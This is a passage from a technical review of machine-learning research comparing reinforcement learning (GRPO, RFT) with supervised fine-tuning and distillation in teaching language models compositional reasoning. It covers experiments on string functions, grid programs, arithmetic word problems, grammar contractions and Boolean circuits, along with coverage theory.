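This is also an ideal starting point for testing whether reward teaches models to separate a solution into its steps. If it does, practice on compositions should enable the models to perform G alone. If reward only strengthens a fused routine, they should get better at compositions but still fail G. Qu reports accuracy on G alone only before reinforcement learning, so the experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities. Kong and colleagues also measured performance on single functions after reinforcement learning in their own task and found a large improvement, but they did not report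 whether those functions had been as completely unavailable beforehand as G was.

Even without that measurement, the table shows that single-skill practice made the worked compositions much more useful. After 300 compositions, Qwen3 solved 75.1% of problems if it had already learned G alone and 0.3% if it had not. This result agrees with what Cheng and colleagues found for questions about invented people.

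### When the model has to find the program

In all the string tasks, the prompt names the operations and the model carries them out. Ma and Anand (2026) set a harder task in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*. Their prompts show several grids of numbers before and after a transformation, and the model has to write a program that performs it. The program can use 119 basic operations, such as rotating a grid or changing one of its colours.

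For func_14(func_2(x)), the prompt specifies the sequence of operations. When the model has to choose the operations itself, a two-operation program has up to 119² = 14,161 possible ordered pairs, and a three-operation program has about 1.7 million possible sequences. Many are impossible because one operation's output doesn't suit the next, but the search is still large. A model that executes every operation perfectly can still choose the wrong ones.

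Ma and Anand counted a task as solved if at least one of 64 programs gave the right output on new grids. The models solved none before fine-tuning. Whether SFT helped depended on whether the training examples were *irreducible*, meaning that no shorter program would work.

The program may be reducible, meaning that a shorter program has the same effect. For example, mirroring a grid vertically and then horizontally is the same as rotating it by 180 degrees, which is a single operation in this language. Rotating and recolouring a grid is irreducible, because no single operation does both. Even when the program is irreducible, a shorter one may still explain the grids in the prompt. If every grid looks the same after rotation, for example, recolouring alone explains all of them. Ma and Anand therefore chose grids that ruled out shorter programs.

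The table gives the share of two-operation tasks that Qwen3-8B solved after SFT on each type of data.

| Programs in the SFT data | Grids chosen to rule out shorter programs | Grids chosen without this check |
|---|---|---|
| Irreducible | 18.3% | 6.9% |
| Reducible | 0.6% | 0.1% |

Ma and Anand conclude that only both properties together produce compositional ability. That is slightly too strong, because irreducible programs with unchecked grids still gave 6.9%. But irreducible programs did much better than reducible ones in both columns. A plausible reason is that a model can fit an example without learning composition if a single operation explains it.

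The share of solved tasks also rose from 0% to 33.6% as the number of irreducible examples rose from 0 to 250. Another test kept the total at 100 examples but replaced irreducible ones with reducible ones, which have a shorter solution. The score fell from 14.7% when 16% of the examples were reducible to 3.6% when 77% were. Some of that fall may reflect the smaller number of irreducible examples rather than harm from the reducible ones.

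Reinforcement learning added little. After SFT on single operations only, GRPO left the model at 0% on compositions. After SFT that included compositions, GRPO raised pass@64 by 2.1 points but gave no gain at 256 or more attempts. Neither GRPO nor Proximal Policy Optimization improved accuracy on programs of three and four operations. Further imitation with 500 extra examples raised pass@64 from 1.0% to 10.6% on programs of three operations, but only from 1.4% to 2.4% on programs of four.

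The starting-model view predicts the zero after SFT on single operations, since GRPO had no successes to reward. The small gain after SFT on compositions fits the view less well, because the model could already solve about a fifth of the two-operation tasks, which should have provided a usable signal. *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* contrasts this small gain with earlier successes on the simpler task of executing nested functions. A model that learns to carry one function's output into the next can do so in every expression, whereas finding the program for one set of grids may help little in finding the program for another. If so, the kind of task matters as well as the model's initial success rate.

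### Problems just beyond the model's reach

In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) kept the model the same and varied the problems used in reinforcement learning. They pretrained a model with 100 million parameters entirely on artificial word problems that needed 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. Because they had generated the whole dataset, they knew it contained no problems that needed more than 10.

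The model solved nearly all problems of the familiar lengths within 128 attempts. It solved some problems with 11 to 14 operations and almost none with 15 to 20. To exclude lucky guesses, the researchers counted an attempt as correct only if every required step was right as well as the answer. They then trained copies of the model with GRPO on problems from different ranges:

- On familiar lengths, pass@1 rose but pass@128 did not, whatever the training range.
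- Training on 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 both in that range and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, with gains of up to 42%.
- During training on 7 to 10 or 17 to 20 operations, the reward levelled off, because the problems were too easy or too hard.

Zhang and colleagues use these results to reconcile the two sides. They suggest that Yue and colleagues found sharpening because they tested on mathematics and programming, which pretraining had covered well, and that the string task left more room for improvement. The results at 15 to 20 operations are especially important because the model almost never solved such problems beforehand, but learned to solve them by practising on shorter ones that it could sometimes solve.

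Krishnamurthy and colleagues also found that harder problems were needed. One of their models had learned only to work backwards from the result. When asked to find the starting number, it solved nearly all problems with 2 to 5 steps but only 38.9% of those with 6 to 9. Reinforcement learning on short problems lowered its score on the longer ones to 25.6%, whereas reinforcement learning on the longer ones raised it to 96.0%.

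#### How much preparation is enough

Zhang and colleagues also varied how much of the pretraining data came from a second setting, which used the same arithmetic in a different story. The data included problems of every length in the usual setting, but only two-operation problems in the second. When these made up 0% or 0.1% of the data, reinforcement learning on both settings did not transfer the model's skills to the second. At 1%, it did, even for problems with 20 operations. One percent of a corpus of 10 billion tokens is 100 million tokens, so the model had still trained on many examples of the second setting.

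The type of example mattered too. In a separate test, the second setting again made up only 0.1% of the data but included problems of every length. The model then carried its skills over to that setting even when reinforcement learning used only the usual one. Including a small number of long worked solutions seems to have made this transfer possible, while the same share of two-operation problems did not, although the two tests differed in other ways.

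Another way to prepare a model is *mid-training*, a stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning that uses the same next-token prediction as pretraining, but on a narrower set of data. Zhang and colleagues divided a fixed computing budget between mid-training and reinforcement learning, both on problems with 11 to 14 operations. Using most of the budget for mid-training and a little for reinforcement learning gave the best pass@1 in that range. On the longest problems, using most of it for reinforcement learning worked better, but combining the two still beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8%.

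In this experiment, mid-training was imitation of worked solutions at the edge of the model's ability. Its success suggests that imitation makes longer solutions possible and reinforcement learning then extends them further. Overlap between the two sets of training data also matters, since Kong and colleagues found the smallest gains on unseen compositions when SFT had already covered the compositions used in reinforcement learning.

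### Starting before pretraining is finished

If the starting model matters this much, the same model should respond differently to rewards at different points in its pretraining. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues tested this in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026). They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and saved copies along the way, then trained some copies directly with GRPO and others with SFT and then GRPO. The problems resembled those in GSM8K.

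After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, reinforcement learning with GRPO raised pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2% to 18%. From 10 billion tokens onwards, direct reinforcement learning did about as well as SFT followed by reinforcement learning, even though the model that skipped SFT had never trained on the worked solutions.

Direct reinforcement learning raised both pass@1 and pass@32, which Bansal and colleagues call expansion. When SFT came first, it raised pass@32 sharply, and reinforcement learning then lowered pass@32 slightly while continuing to raise pass@1, which is sharpening. They conclude that sharpening results from the earlier SFT and not from reinforcement learning itself.

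But both routes ended with similar pass@32, as one started low and rose, while the other had already risen during SFT. "Expansion" and "sharpening" describe the change from the starting model, not how much the final model can do. Thirty-two attempts is also a small number for this question, since some base models tested by Yue and colleagues needed hundreds to catch up.

The worked solutions mattered when there were enough of them per problem. With one solution per problem, SFT did worse than direct reinforcement learning on pass@1. With about 23, SFT alone beat both methods that used rewards on pass@8 and pass@32. These results agree with evidence from Hou and colleagues that having only one solution per problem puts imitation at a disadvantage.

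GRPO's early success also depended on the random seed for some copies saved between 4 and 10 billion tokens, and the main results show the successful runs. On the harder MATH problems, direct reinforcement learning still did worse than SFT followed by reinforcement learning. Pretraining a larger, 4-billion-parameter model didn't close that gap, but adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text to the smaller model's pretraining narrowed it.

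More rollouts could not replace that preparation. Bansal and colleagues found similar final accuracy with 5 and 64 rollouts per problem, even on problems the model had rarely solved. The base model's pass@k before training better predicted the final result.

### What theory says about rare solutions

Theoretical work on *coverage* explains why the starting model's rare successes matter so much. In this literature, coverage refers to whole responses and not to single skills. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, compare the model with a reference that produces good responses, and ask how many of those responses are far rarer in the model. Let π(y|x) be the reference's probability of response y to problem x, and π̂(y|x) the model's. The coverage profile is

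Cov_N = the probability that π(y|x) / π̂(y|x) ≥ N,

for responses drawn from the reference. Low values are better.

Suppose the reference solves a problem by either of two methods, each half the time, with one fixed response per method. The model gives one of these responses with probability 40% and the other with probability 0.01%. The ratios of the reference's probability to the model's are then 0.5/0.4 = 1.25 and 0.5/0.0001 = 5,000. At N = 100, half of the reference's responses have a ratio above N, so Cov_N is 0.5. At N = 10,000, none do, so Cov_N is 0.

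Chen, Huang and colleagues prove that good coverage is necessary and sufficient for success at Best-of-N, which draws N responses and keeps the best. For GRPO, they say only that some form of coverage is thought to be necessary. They also show that cross-entropy, the usual measure of progress in pretraining, can predict later success poorly. In one experiment, a model kept getting closer to the reference on average while its coverage got worse.

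Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, separate two costs: checking responses and generating them. In the simplified class of models that they study, deliberate exploration can keep the number of checks manageable even when coverage is poor. The number of samples, however, is at least of the order of

min(C, e^(R/β)),

where C is the largest ratio between the best policy's probability for a response and the starting model's, R is the maximum reward and β is the strength of the penalty for drift. If C is a million and the penalty is weak, the trainer needs something like a million samples. Careful exploration reduces the number of answers to check but can't avoid that cost.

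Solutions built from steps may be an exception. Under additional assumptions, Foster and colleagues show that with step-by-step exploration, the computation needed depends on the coverage of single tokens instead of whole responses. If a solution needs three independent choices and the model makes each correctly 1% of the time, the whole solution appears about once in a million attempts, but each correct choice appears about once in a hundred. GRPO with a final-answer reward samples complete attempts, so in this example its initial chance of sampling the solution is one in a million per attempt.

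*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) gives a more pessimistic worst-case result for outcome rewards, in which any method may need exponentially many reward checks to improve significantly on the base model. This doesn't conflict with the successes above, because the worst case may not resemble a task whose problems have steps in common.

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) shows the effect of coverage experimentally. A model that had first learned the correct derivation through SFT reached about 85% during reinforcement learning, while the unmodified model stalled near 10% because it rarely sampled the full chain of reasoning. This shows that coverage makes learning easier, but because SFT supplied the solution that was later rewarded, it doesn't test whether a model can build a solution from parts.

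### A score of zero can mean different things

Reinforcement learning may help even on problems that the starting model always fails. *Compositional Skill Acquisition in Agentic Pipelines via Reinforcement Learning and Knowledge Distillation* compares reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) and distillation on 100 coding tasks for AI agents. On tasks that required recovering from errors, RLVR raised a small model's score from 0.000 to 1.000. On categories where the model rarely succeeded and rewards were therefore sparse, RLVR scored 0.000. Distillation solved one of these categories, tool and API use, and gave the best overall result, a rise of 0.62 on held-out tasks.

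The benchmark has only 100 tasks in four categories, so results on a few tasks could change these scores considerably. The teacher in distillation also supplies information that a reward does not. Still, a starting score of zero did not predict whether reinforcement learning would fail. The two methods failed on different categories, so the study recommends distillation first and RLVR afterwards.

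One reason is that a test includes far fewer attempts than a training run. Qu's test included 9,600 attempts (64 on each of 150 problems), whereas the string-function training run by Yuan and colleagues included about 154,000. If a model succeeded once in 20,000 attempts, the test would probably contain no successes, but the training run would contain about eight. GRPO also gives such rare successes a large weight.

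Training can also extend the range of problems a model can solve. Gemma went from solving none of the test problems to solving nearly half, apparently because of a few successes on other problems, and the model that Zhang and colleagues trained on problems with 11 to 14 operations learned to solve problems with 15 to 20. A measurement before training is therefore more useful for predicting whether a model can start learning than for predicting how much it will eventually learn.

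For this reason, Zhang and colleagues recommend choosing training problems that the model fails on its first attempt but solves at least once in k attempts, and repeating the selection as the model improves. Problems that were once too hard for the model can then enter the training set.

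## What the model's own attempts contribute

Even when a trainer picks problems at the right level, it is unclear what a model gains from attempting them itself instead of copying good solutions. The usual answer is "on-policy exploration", which covers three things that can occur separately: the model trains on states its own steps led to, the trainer draws new attempts as the model improves, and the updates use failures as well as successes.

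The states a model reaches in its own attempts matter because a clean solution never shows what to do after a mistake. If a model working on func_10(func_14(func_2("htoek"))) skips deleting the vowels, it reaches the string "hhttooeekk", which a clean solution would not contain. *Reasoning Compression with Mixed-Policy Distillation* (2026) applies this argument to distillation. A student trained only on its teacher's traces is not trained on the imperfect states it may produce itself, so it has trouble recovering from them and its errors accumulate.

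One round of RFT already trains the model on states from its own attempts. Online RFT adds fresh samples, and GRPO adds failed attempts. Abdulsalam and colleagues compare on-policy RFT with GRPO on the same problems and with the same reward, so their experiment mainly tests how much the failed attempts contribute.

### A grammar with a token limit

The task uses rewriting rules for an alphabet of 20 letters. Each letter can expand into one, two or three strings of two to six letters, and no two letters share a string. In one such grammar, the letter a expands into qs, q into nd or imr, and s into iq, bb or fflgj. A contraction replaces a string with its letter.

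Abdulsalam and colleagues pretrained a small transformer from scratch on random chains of single expansions and contractions, which did not lead towards any goal. In the next stage, the model had to contract a word to a single target letter. With the word ndiq and the target a, a solution is:

```
ndiq → qiq   (nd becomes q)
qiq  → qs    (iq becomes s)
qs   → a     (qs becomes a)
```

An attempt earns a reward of 1 if its steps have the right format, each step starts from the word the last one produced, and the final letter is the target. The reward does not check whether a step follows the rules. The researchers know all the rules, however, so they could sort every contraction into one of four types:

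- A *primitive* contraction applies one rule, such as nd → q.
- A *macro* contraction does the work of several successive ones, such as qiq → a, which combines iq → s with qs → a.
- A *parallel* contraction applies independent rules at once, such as ndiq → qs.
- A *spurious* contraction is any other rewrite, such as nd → s.

The pretraining data contained only the primitive type. The study's conference abstract, *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, calls macros "sequential compositions", which connects them to the chained functions of the string task.

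Each attempt can use at most 256 tokens. A solution made of primitive steps fits within this limit at difficulty level 1, is one step too long at level 2, and grows by one more step at each level up to 5. Problems above level 1 therefore need shortcuts, which may be valid or invalid. Training used levels 1 to 3, with 60% of the problems at level 1, and the test used all five levels.

### Slow progress and late shortcuts

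The table gives the percentage of test problems that the pretrained model solved at least once. There were 16 problems at each level.

| Attempts per problem | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 50.0 | 6.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 256 | 50.0 | 12.5 | 6.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,024 | 62.5 | 18.8 | 6.3 | 0 | 0 |

Before GRPO, the model failed all 32,768 attempts at level 4 and 5 problems, so its average success rate on them was probably below 1 in 10,000. After GRPO, it solved problems at both levels within 16 attempts, although it had never trained on either level.

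The token limit partly explains those zeros. With more tokens, the pretrained model might have solved some of these problems by primitive steps. The result shows only that the model had no practical way to solve them briefly, and that it found one during reinforcement learning.

RFT improved faster than GRPO at first, especially on the easier levels, and then levelled off. GRPO kept improving, and its lead was largest on the hardest problems. The GRPO model's early successes consisted mostly of primitive contractions. Macros became more common from around iteration 5,000 and overtook primitive contractions by about iteration 12,500, while parallel contractions appeared later still. The model discovered new macros fastest around iteration 10,000. By the end, most of the macros in its attempts had already appeared at earlier checkpoints, so it was drawing on a stable set of shortcuts.

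The model trained with RFT also tried many shortcuts, so a lack of exploration does not explain why it stalled. It found fewer valid macros than the model trained with GRPO and reused them less. A large share of its shortcuts remained spurious throughout training, while spurious shortcuts stayed rare with GRPO. Abdulsalam and colleagues conclude that the advantage of reinforcement learning comes from selecting shortcuts rather than trying more of them.

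### How failures can separate good steps from bad ones

Their explanation follows from the GRPO advantages. Call anything that a trace either contains or lacks a feature, such as a particular spurious contraction. Suppose n of G attempts succeed, and the feature occurs in k⁺ of the successes and k⁻ of the failures. With the formulas given earlier for successes and failures, the attempts with the feature have a total advantage of

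k⁺ · √((G − n)/n) − k⁻ · √(n/(G − n)) = √(n(G − n)) · (k⁺/n − k⁻/(G − n)).

The square root on the right is positive whenever the group contains both successes and failures, so the sign of the bracket determines whether a feature becomes more or less likely. GRPO makes a feature more likely if it occurs in a larger share of the successes than of the failures.

For example, suppose 2 of 8 attempts succeed, and a spurious step occurs in 1 success and 5 failures. The bracket is 1/2 − 5/6 = −1/3 and the square root is √12 ≈ 3.46, so the total is about −1.15. GRPO suppresses the step even though it occurred in a successful attempt. RFT discards the 6 failures and trains on the 2 successes, so it copies the step along with the rest of its trace. Abdulsalam and colleagues call such a step a passenger because it appears in a successful attempt without helping to cause the success.

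Copying the trace may not make the step more common, though. The model used the step in 6 of 8 attempts, or 75%, but only half of the traces that RFT keeps contain it, so a model that matched those traces exactly would use it less often than before. If attempts with the step kept succeeding 1 time in 6 and attempts without it 1 time in 2, further rounds of RFT would reduce the step's frequency to 25% and then 10%.

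RFT's persistent spurious steps must therefore come from something this average leaves out, and the experiment's small groups of 4 attempts are a likely cause. If all 4 attempts contain a spurious step and only one succeeds, the bracket is 1/1 − 3/3 = 0, so GRPO neither reinforces nor discourages the step, while RFT reinforces it. If all 4 succeed, GRPO makes no update, but RFT trains on all 4 traces, including any invalid steps. Groups where every attempt succeeds become more common as the model gets better at easy problems, which could explain why RFT starts well and then stalls.

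The derivation also ignores clipping, the penalty for drift and differences between tokens. The experiment did not include a version of GRPO without negative advantages, and RFT differed from GRPO in using a supervised update as well as in discarding failures. The contrast between successes and failures is a good explanation of the results, but the experiment does not completely isolate its effect.

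*Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) reports that SFT on corrupted traces lowered a model's accuracy. GRPO on ordinary GSM8K problems then restored it almost to the level reached with clean traces, even when all the SFT traces were corrupt. The contrast predicts this for bad steps that are more common in failures, although the paper compared GRPO with SFT alone, not with RFT.

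### Practice in sustained reduction

GRPO could select macros only if the pretrained model occasionally produced something like them. To test what made this possible, Abdulsalam and colleagues varied how often contractions occurred in the pretraining chains. They multiplied the weight of every available contraction by a number ρ, which was 4 in the main experiment. If a word allows three expansions and one contraction, the next step is a contraction with probability 1/4 when ρ = 1 and 4/7 when ρ = 4.

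With a low ρ, reinforcement learning never reliably produced macros or parallel contractions. Higher values made them appear earlier and in larger numbers. But raising ρ makes contractions both more common overall and more likely to follow one another. To separate these effects, the researchers built another dataset that had about as many contractions as the one with ρ = 2 but fewer in succession. The model pretrained on it behaved much like the one pretrained with ρ = 1.

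So the models benefited from practice in contracting a word several times in a row, not from the number of contractions they had seen. This refines the idea that a model needs the atomic skills first. All these models had learned the primitive rules, but they differed in how much they had practiced using the output of one contraction as the input to the next.

### The same test with a pretrained language model

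The letters in the grammar have no meaning, so a macro such as qiq → a is a fixed string that the model could memorise. Abdulsalam and colleagues therefore repeated the test with Qwen3-4B on simplifying Boolean circuits, which combine true-or-false inputs through logical operations called gates. They replaced the names of the gates with meaningless tokens and used SFT to teach the model what each token meant and how to simplify a circuit by eliminating one gate at a time. GRPO then rewarded only the final answer, with a limit of 128 tokens.

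A solution that eliminated one gate at a time fitted within the line limit at the easiest level but was one to four lines too long at the other four. After SFT, the model solved 39 of 40 problems at the easiest level and hardly any at the others, even with 1,024 attempts per problem. After GRPO, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 at those other four levels within 16 attempts. Each of these solutions used at least one valid macro.

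Variable names changed from problem to problem, so the model could not reuse a macro as a memorised string. The table shows the simplifications it applied correctly, none of which had been demonstrated during SFT. In the table, ⊕ means "one or the other but not both", ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not".

| Simplification | Needed during GRPO | Correct uses |
|---|---|---|
| X ⊕ (Y ⊕ Y) → X | Yes | 20 of 20 |
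| X ∧ (Y ⊕ ¬Y) → X | Yes | 22 of 22 |
| X ∨ (Y ⊕ Y) → X | No | 7 of 9 |
| (X ∧ Y) ∨ X → X | No | 0 of 11 |

The third simplification is the most informative because it extended a familiar operation to a new setting. The model had already learned to remove Y ⊕ Y, which is always false, when it followed ⊕. The model never used the fourth simplification, which works differently because no part of the expression has a constant value. Reinforcement learning had taught the model operations that carried over to a closely related case but not to simplification in general.

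This test compared GRPO with the model after SFT, not with RFT. It strengthens the case that training by reward can build reusable shortcuts, but it doesn't measure how much of the gain came from failures.

### Rejection methods that nearly keep up

In mathematics, learning from successes alone can nearly match GRPO. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tested RAFT, another name for RFT that keeps drawing samples from the current model. It also tested RAFT++, which adds two features of GRPO and Proximal Policy Optimization: a correction for samples from a slightly older version of the model, and a cap on the size of each update. The training problems came from a set of about 860,000, and the model made four attempts at each.

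The table shows average percentage accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks. Reinforce is a simpler reinforcement-learning method, used here with a reward of +1 or −1 for each attempt.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| Reinforce | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |

RAFT++ never trains on failed attempts, yet it finished within a point of GRPO on both models. It learned faster than GRPO at first, slowed after about 100 iterations and ended slightly behind. The same sequence occurred in the grammar.

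Xiong and colleagues attribute the slowdown to a loss of variety. With RAFT++, the model's choices became predictable much sooner than with GRPO, and it stopped finding new solutions. When they relaxed the upper limit on updates for the Llama model, its choices stayed more varied and RAFT++ did better late in training. On this account, failures help because they keep the model exploring. Abdulsalam and colleagues reject this explanation for their own results, because their RFT model kept trying new shortcuts, most of them invalid. Both accounts can be right, because RFT could lose variety on one task but keep trying new, mostly bad steps on another.

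Training on failed attempts can also do harm. In tests with the Llama model, Reinforce improved most when Xiong and colleagues removed the problems on which every attempt had failed. A reward of −1 makes every step the model took on such a problem less likely, including the correct ones, and there is no successful attempt to indicate which steps to keep. GRPO avoids this because its advantages are all zero when every attempt at a problem fails. Xiong and colleagues think this is the main reason GRPO outperforms Reinforce.

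That explanation seems incomplete. When all attempts fail, subtracting the group's average reward also gives each one a score of zero. Yet when Xiong and colleagues added only this step to Reinforce, the reward did not improve, so something else about the choice of data or the size of the updates must matter too.

The small gap in mathematics and the large one in the grammar may reflect how often the starting model could already find solutions. The mathematics model was pretrained on plenty of relevant material, and the benchmarks measured average accuracy. In the grammar, the hardest problems required shortcuts that the starting model almost never produced in full, so a method had to build them from partial successes. Copying successful attempts seems nearly enough when good solutions are already common, but less so when most successful traces still contain bad steps.

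### How much fresh samples are worth

The iterated RFT run on string functions drew new samples in each round and still failed to teach composition, but its settings made the result hard to interpret. In *Is it RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) compared RFT with GRPO more carefully and registered the main hypotheses before any training. In each problem, the model must filter and transform a range of whole numbers, then compute a final result such as a count or a sum. Chaudhry trained Qwen3-4B-Base on at most 100 problems, using either GRPO or RFT. For each of three sets of training problems, Chaudhry tried nine combinations of settings for RFT and only one for GRPO, so that a poorly tuned RFT baseline could not explain a win for GRPO.

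Accuracy on the main test was 67.3% before training. Training with GRPO on 73 problems that the base model solved in some but not all of eight attempts raised it to 77.8%. RFT on the same problems, with samples from the base model, left it at 66.9%. Three rounds of RFT, each with samples from the latest model, reached 70.1%. Fresh samples therefore closed 3.2 points, or about 30%, of the 10.9-point gap between GRPO and RFT with base-model samples.

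That share is uncertain because the iterated version also trained for more steps and on more traces, and because testing the same model on a different machine could change its score by up to 2.3 points. The other 70% includes the effect of failures, but also the effects of refreshing the samples 300 times instead of 3, a higher learning rate and more attempts. Chaudhry did not test the version of RFT that nearly matched GRPO in mathematics, which refreshes the samples at every step.

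The makeup of its data may also have held RFT back. GRPO gained most on hard problems, where accuracy rose from 29.0% to 40.7–58.0%, depending on the training set. RFT kept every correct trace, so problems the model already solved easily dominated its data. In the mixed-difficulty set, only 595 of 7,961 traces came from hard problems. GRPO corrects this imbalance by itself, because groups in which every attempt succeeds have no effect on the model. On the mixed problems, the share of groups in which all attempts had the same outcome rose from 26–29% early in training to 61–70% at the end.

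GRPO did not increase the number of problems the model could solve. With 64 attempts at each, the base model solved 98.0% and the GRPO models solved 95.7% to 96.7%. Here, the failures and fresh samples helped the model reliably produce solutions it had rarely found before, whereas in the grammar task they apparently helped it build new ones.

Chaudhry also discusses work by Zhu and colleagues (2025), who separated the reward for correct attempts from the penalty for incorrect ones. Reinforcing only the correct attempts raised pass@1 but lowered pass@k for larger k, while penalising only the incorrect ones often worked as well as full GRPO. This is more direct evidence that failed attempts are useful than a comparison with RFT would be, because both versions used reinforcement learning.

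### Changing only who writes the traces

Distillation allows a cleaner test of what the model's own states and fresh samples contribute, because the student can learn from a teacher's probabilities on any trace, whoever wrote it. At each position, training moves the student's probabilities for the next token towards the teacher's. There is no reward, so training does not treat failed attempts differently from successful ones.

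Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (*On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, 2026) used this method to train students with about 1 billion parameters on medical, scientific and arithmetic problems. The teacher wrote the traces in some runs, and the current student wrote them in others. The researchers also varied the learning rate and measured the difference between the two models with either forward KL, which gives most weight to tokens that are likely under the teacher, or reverse KL, which gives most weight to tokens that are likely under the student.

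On problems like those in training, the student's and teacher's traces worked about equally well, with average accuracies of 72% and 73% at the best settings. Training on its own traces also did not protect the student from forgetting other skills, an advantage that researchers often attribute to on-policy training. Whichever model had written the traces, scores on other benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points at the lower learning rate and fell by 11 to 14 points at the higher one. With reverse KL, however, the student's own traces worked better than the teacher's at the lower learning rate.

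The benefit appeared on harder problems. Students that had learned to combine three numbers in the Countdown task then attempted problems with four, and those trained on their own traces scored 10% to 15% higher on either measure. This result bears most directly on whether a model can reuse familiar steps in longer solutions. It suggests that practicing from states it reaches itself helps a model solve problems harder than those it trained on.

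But the advantage did not last reliably. After 300 further steps of RLVR on four-number problems, the best results came from students that had learned from the teacher's traces, even though some started near 0%. Training on the model's own states may matter less during distillation if the model will reach those states later through reinforcement learning. Piskorz and colleagues worked only with small students and fairly short traces. In a single run with longer mathematical solutions, the student with the best score had trained on its own traces.

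A trace can also resemble the model's own attempts without being one. Karan, Chen and Du (2026), in *Finetuning with Sampling*, start from an expert's solution and revise it until it reads more like something the model would write. Their target is the model's own distribution restricted to correct traces. If p(x) is the probability that the model writes trace x, the target probability is

p(x) / (the total probability of all correct traces)

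for a correct trace and zero for any other. RFT draws from this same distribution when it discards wrong attempts, but for a problem that the model solves once in a million attempts, RFT would need about a million samples to find one trace.

The method avoids this search by proposing a revision that keeps the solution correct and then deciding whether to accept it. In the simplest case, where a revision and its reversal are equally likely to be proposed, the method always accepts a revision to which the model assigns a higher probability, and accepts one that is a quarter as probable 25% of the time. Accepting some less probable revisions lets it sample the whole target distribution instead of settling on one high-probability solution.

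The model then trains on the revised traces by ordinary SFT. On chemistry problems, this worked better than either SFT on the original traces or a method in which the model learned from its own attempts with the expert's solution as guidance. It also preserved more of the model's earlier abilities. Karan and colleagues thus kept part of the benefit of on-policy data while relying on the expert to find the solutions.

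Hou and colleagues found a similar effect when they compared sources of supervised fine-tuning data in mathematics. With one trace per problem, traces from a version of the student that had already had reinforcement learning led to better scores on broader tasks than traces from the larger Qwen3-14B. A mixture with 70% of its traces from the student worked better than either source alone, so both similarity to the model and some variety helped.

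Some of those scores probably reflect answer format as well as reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, the base model scored 9.2% and the model trained by GRPO scored 45.7%. SFT on the student's traces gave 19.4%, and SFT on the larger model's traces gave 1.1%. Random guessing would give about 10%, so 1.1% suggests that most answers were not in the form the test expected. Training on its own style of writing may simply have helped the student keep to the expected format.

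The training objective can also matter when the traces stay the same. *On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the loss for each token by p, the probability the model gives that token. In ordinary SFT, the size of the update contains a factor of 1/p, which is 100 for a token with a probability of 1%. Multiplying by p cancels this factor. The method generalised better than standard SFT on several mathematics and programming benchmarks. However, the model also learns less from steps it gives a low probability, which could be a disadvantage when those are the steps it lacks.

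### "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes"

Much of this work responds to a broader claim by Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. They tested a Llama model that can process images on two tasks, each in text and image versions. In a card game, the model had to combine four numbers to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. A navigation task used compass directions in training and instructions such as "left" and "slightly right" in the test.

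The table gives accuracy under the changed rules, in percent.

| Task | Starting model | After more SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards, images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

Every score rose after reinforcement learning and fell after SFT. But the gains on the card game were only 3 to 3.5 points, and the largest change in the table was a drop after SFT. Reinforcement learning also started from a model that had already had some SFT, which Chu and colleagues found necessary to stabilise the format of its answers. The two methods differed in the source of the traces, the feedback and the objective, so the comparison cannot show which of these mattered.

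Lin reproduced the collapse and traced much of it to training prompts that never changed. In the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, a model trained on the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right" failed completely when the prompt asked for numbers instead. When Lin kept the new prompt but scored the answers by the old commands, a Qwen model succeeded 93% of the time, so it could still solve the puzzle but ignored the new instructions. When the command names varied during training, SFT on answers alone reached success rates of 84% to 92% with unfamiliar names.

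Adding worked reasoning raised this to between 97% and 100%, compared with 55% to 76% for reinforcement learning. This comparison probably understates what reinforcement learning can do, since the Llama version of that baseline solved only 43% of ordinary Sokoban problems. The card game also had an exception, as the Llama model scored 37% on five-card hands after reinforcement learning and 23% with worked reasoning. The worked reasoning came from a model that had itself trained by reinforcement learning on each task, so the method still depended on a model's rewarded attempts.

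Another explanation is the difficulty of the training examples. According to Chaudhry, *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, argues that reinforcement learning automatically concentrates on problems with mixed outcomes, and that SFT on data filtered by difficulty can generalise better than GRPO. In Chaudhry's experiment, however, RFT scored 2.7 points lower when restricted to problems with mixed outcomes than with the full set. Filtering may matter more when the training labels come from outside than when the model writes its own traces.

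Reinforcement learning does not always generalise either. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) reports that a model can learn the intended strategy on its training task but fall back on a fragile alternative when the task changes.

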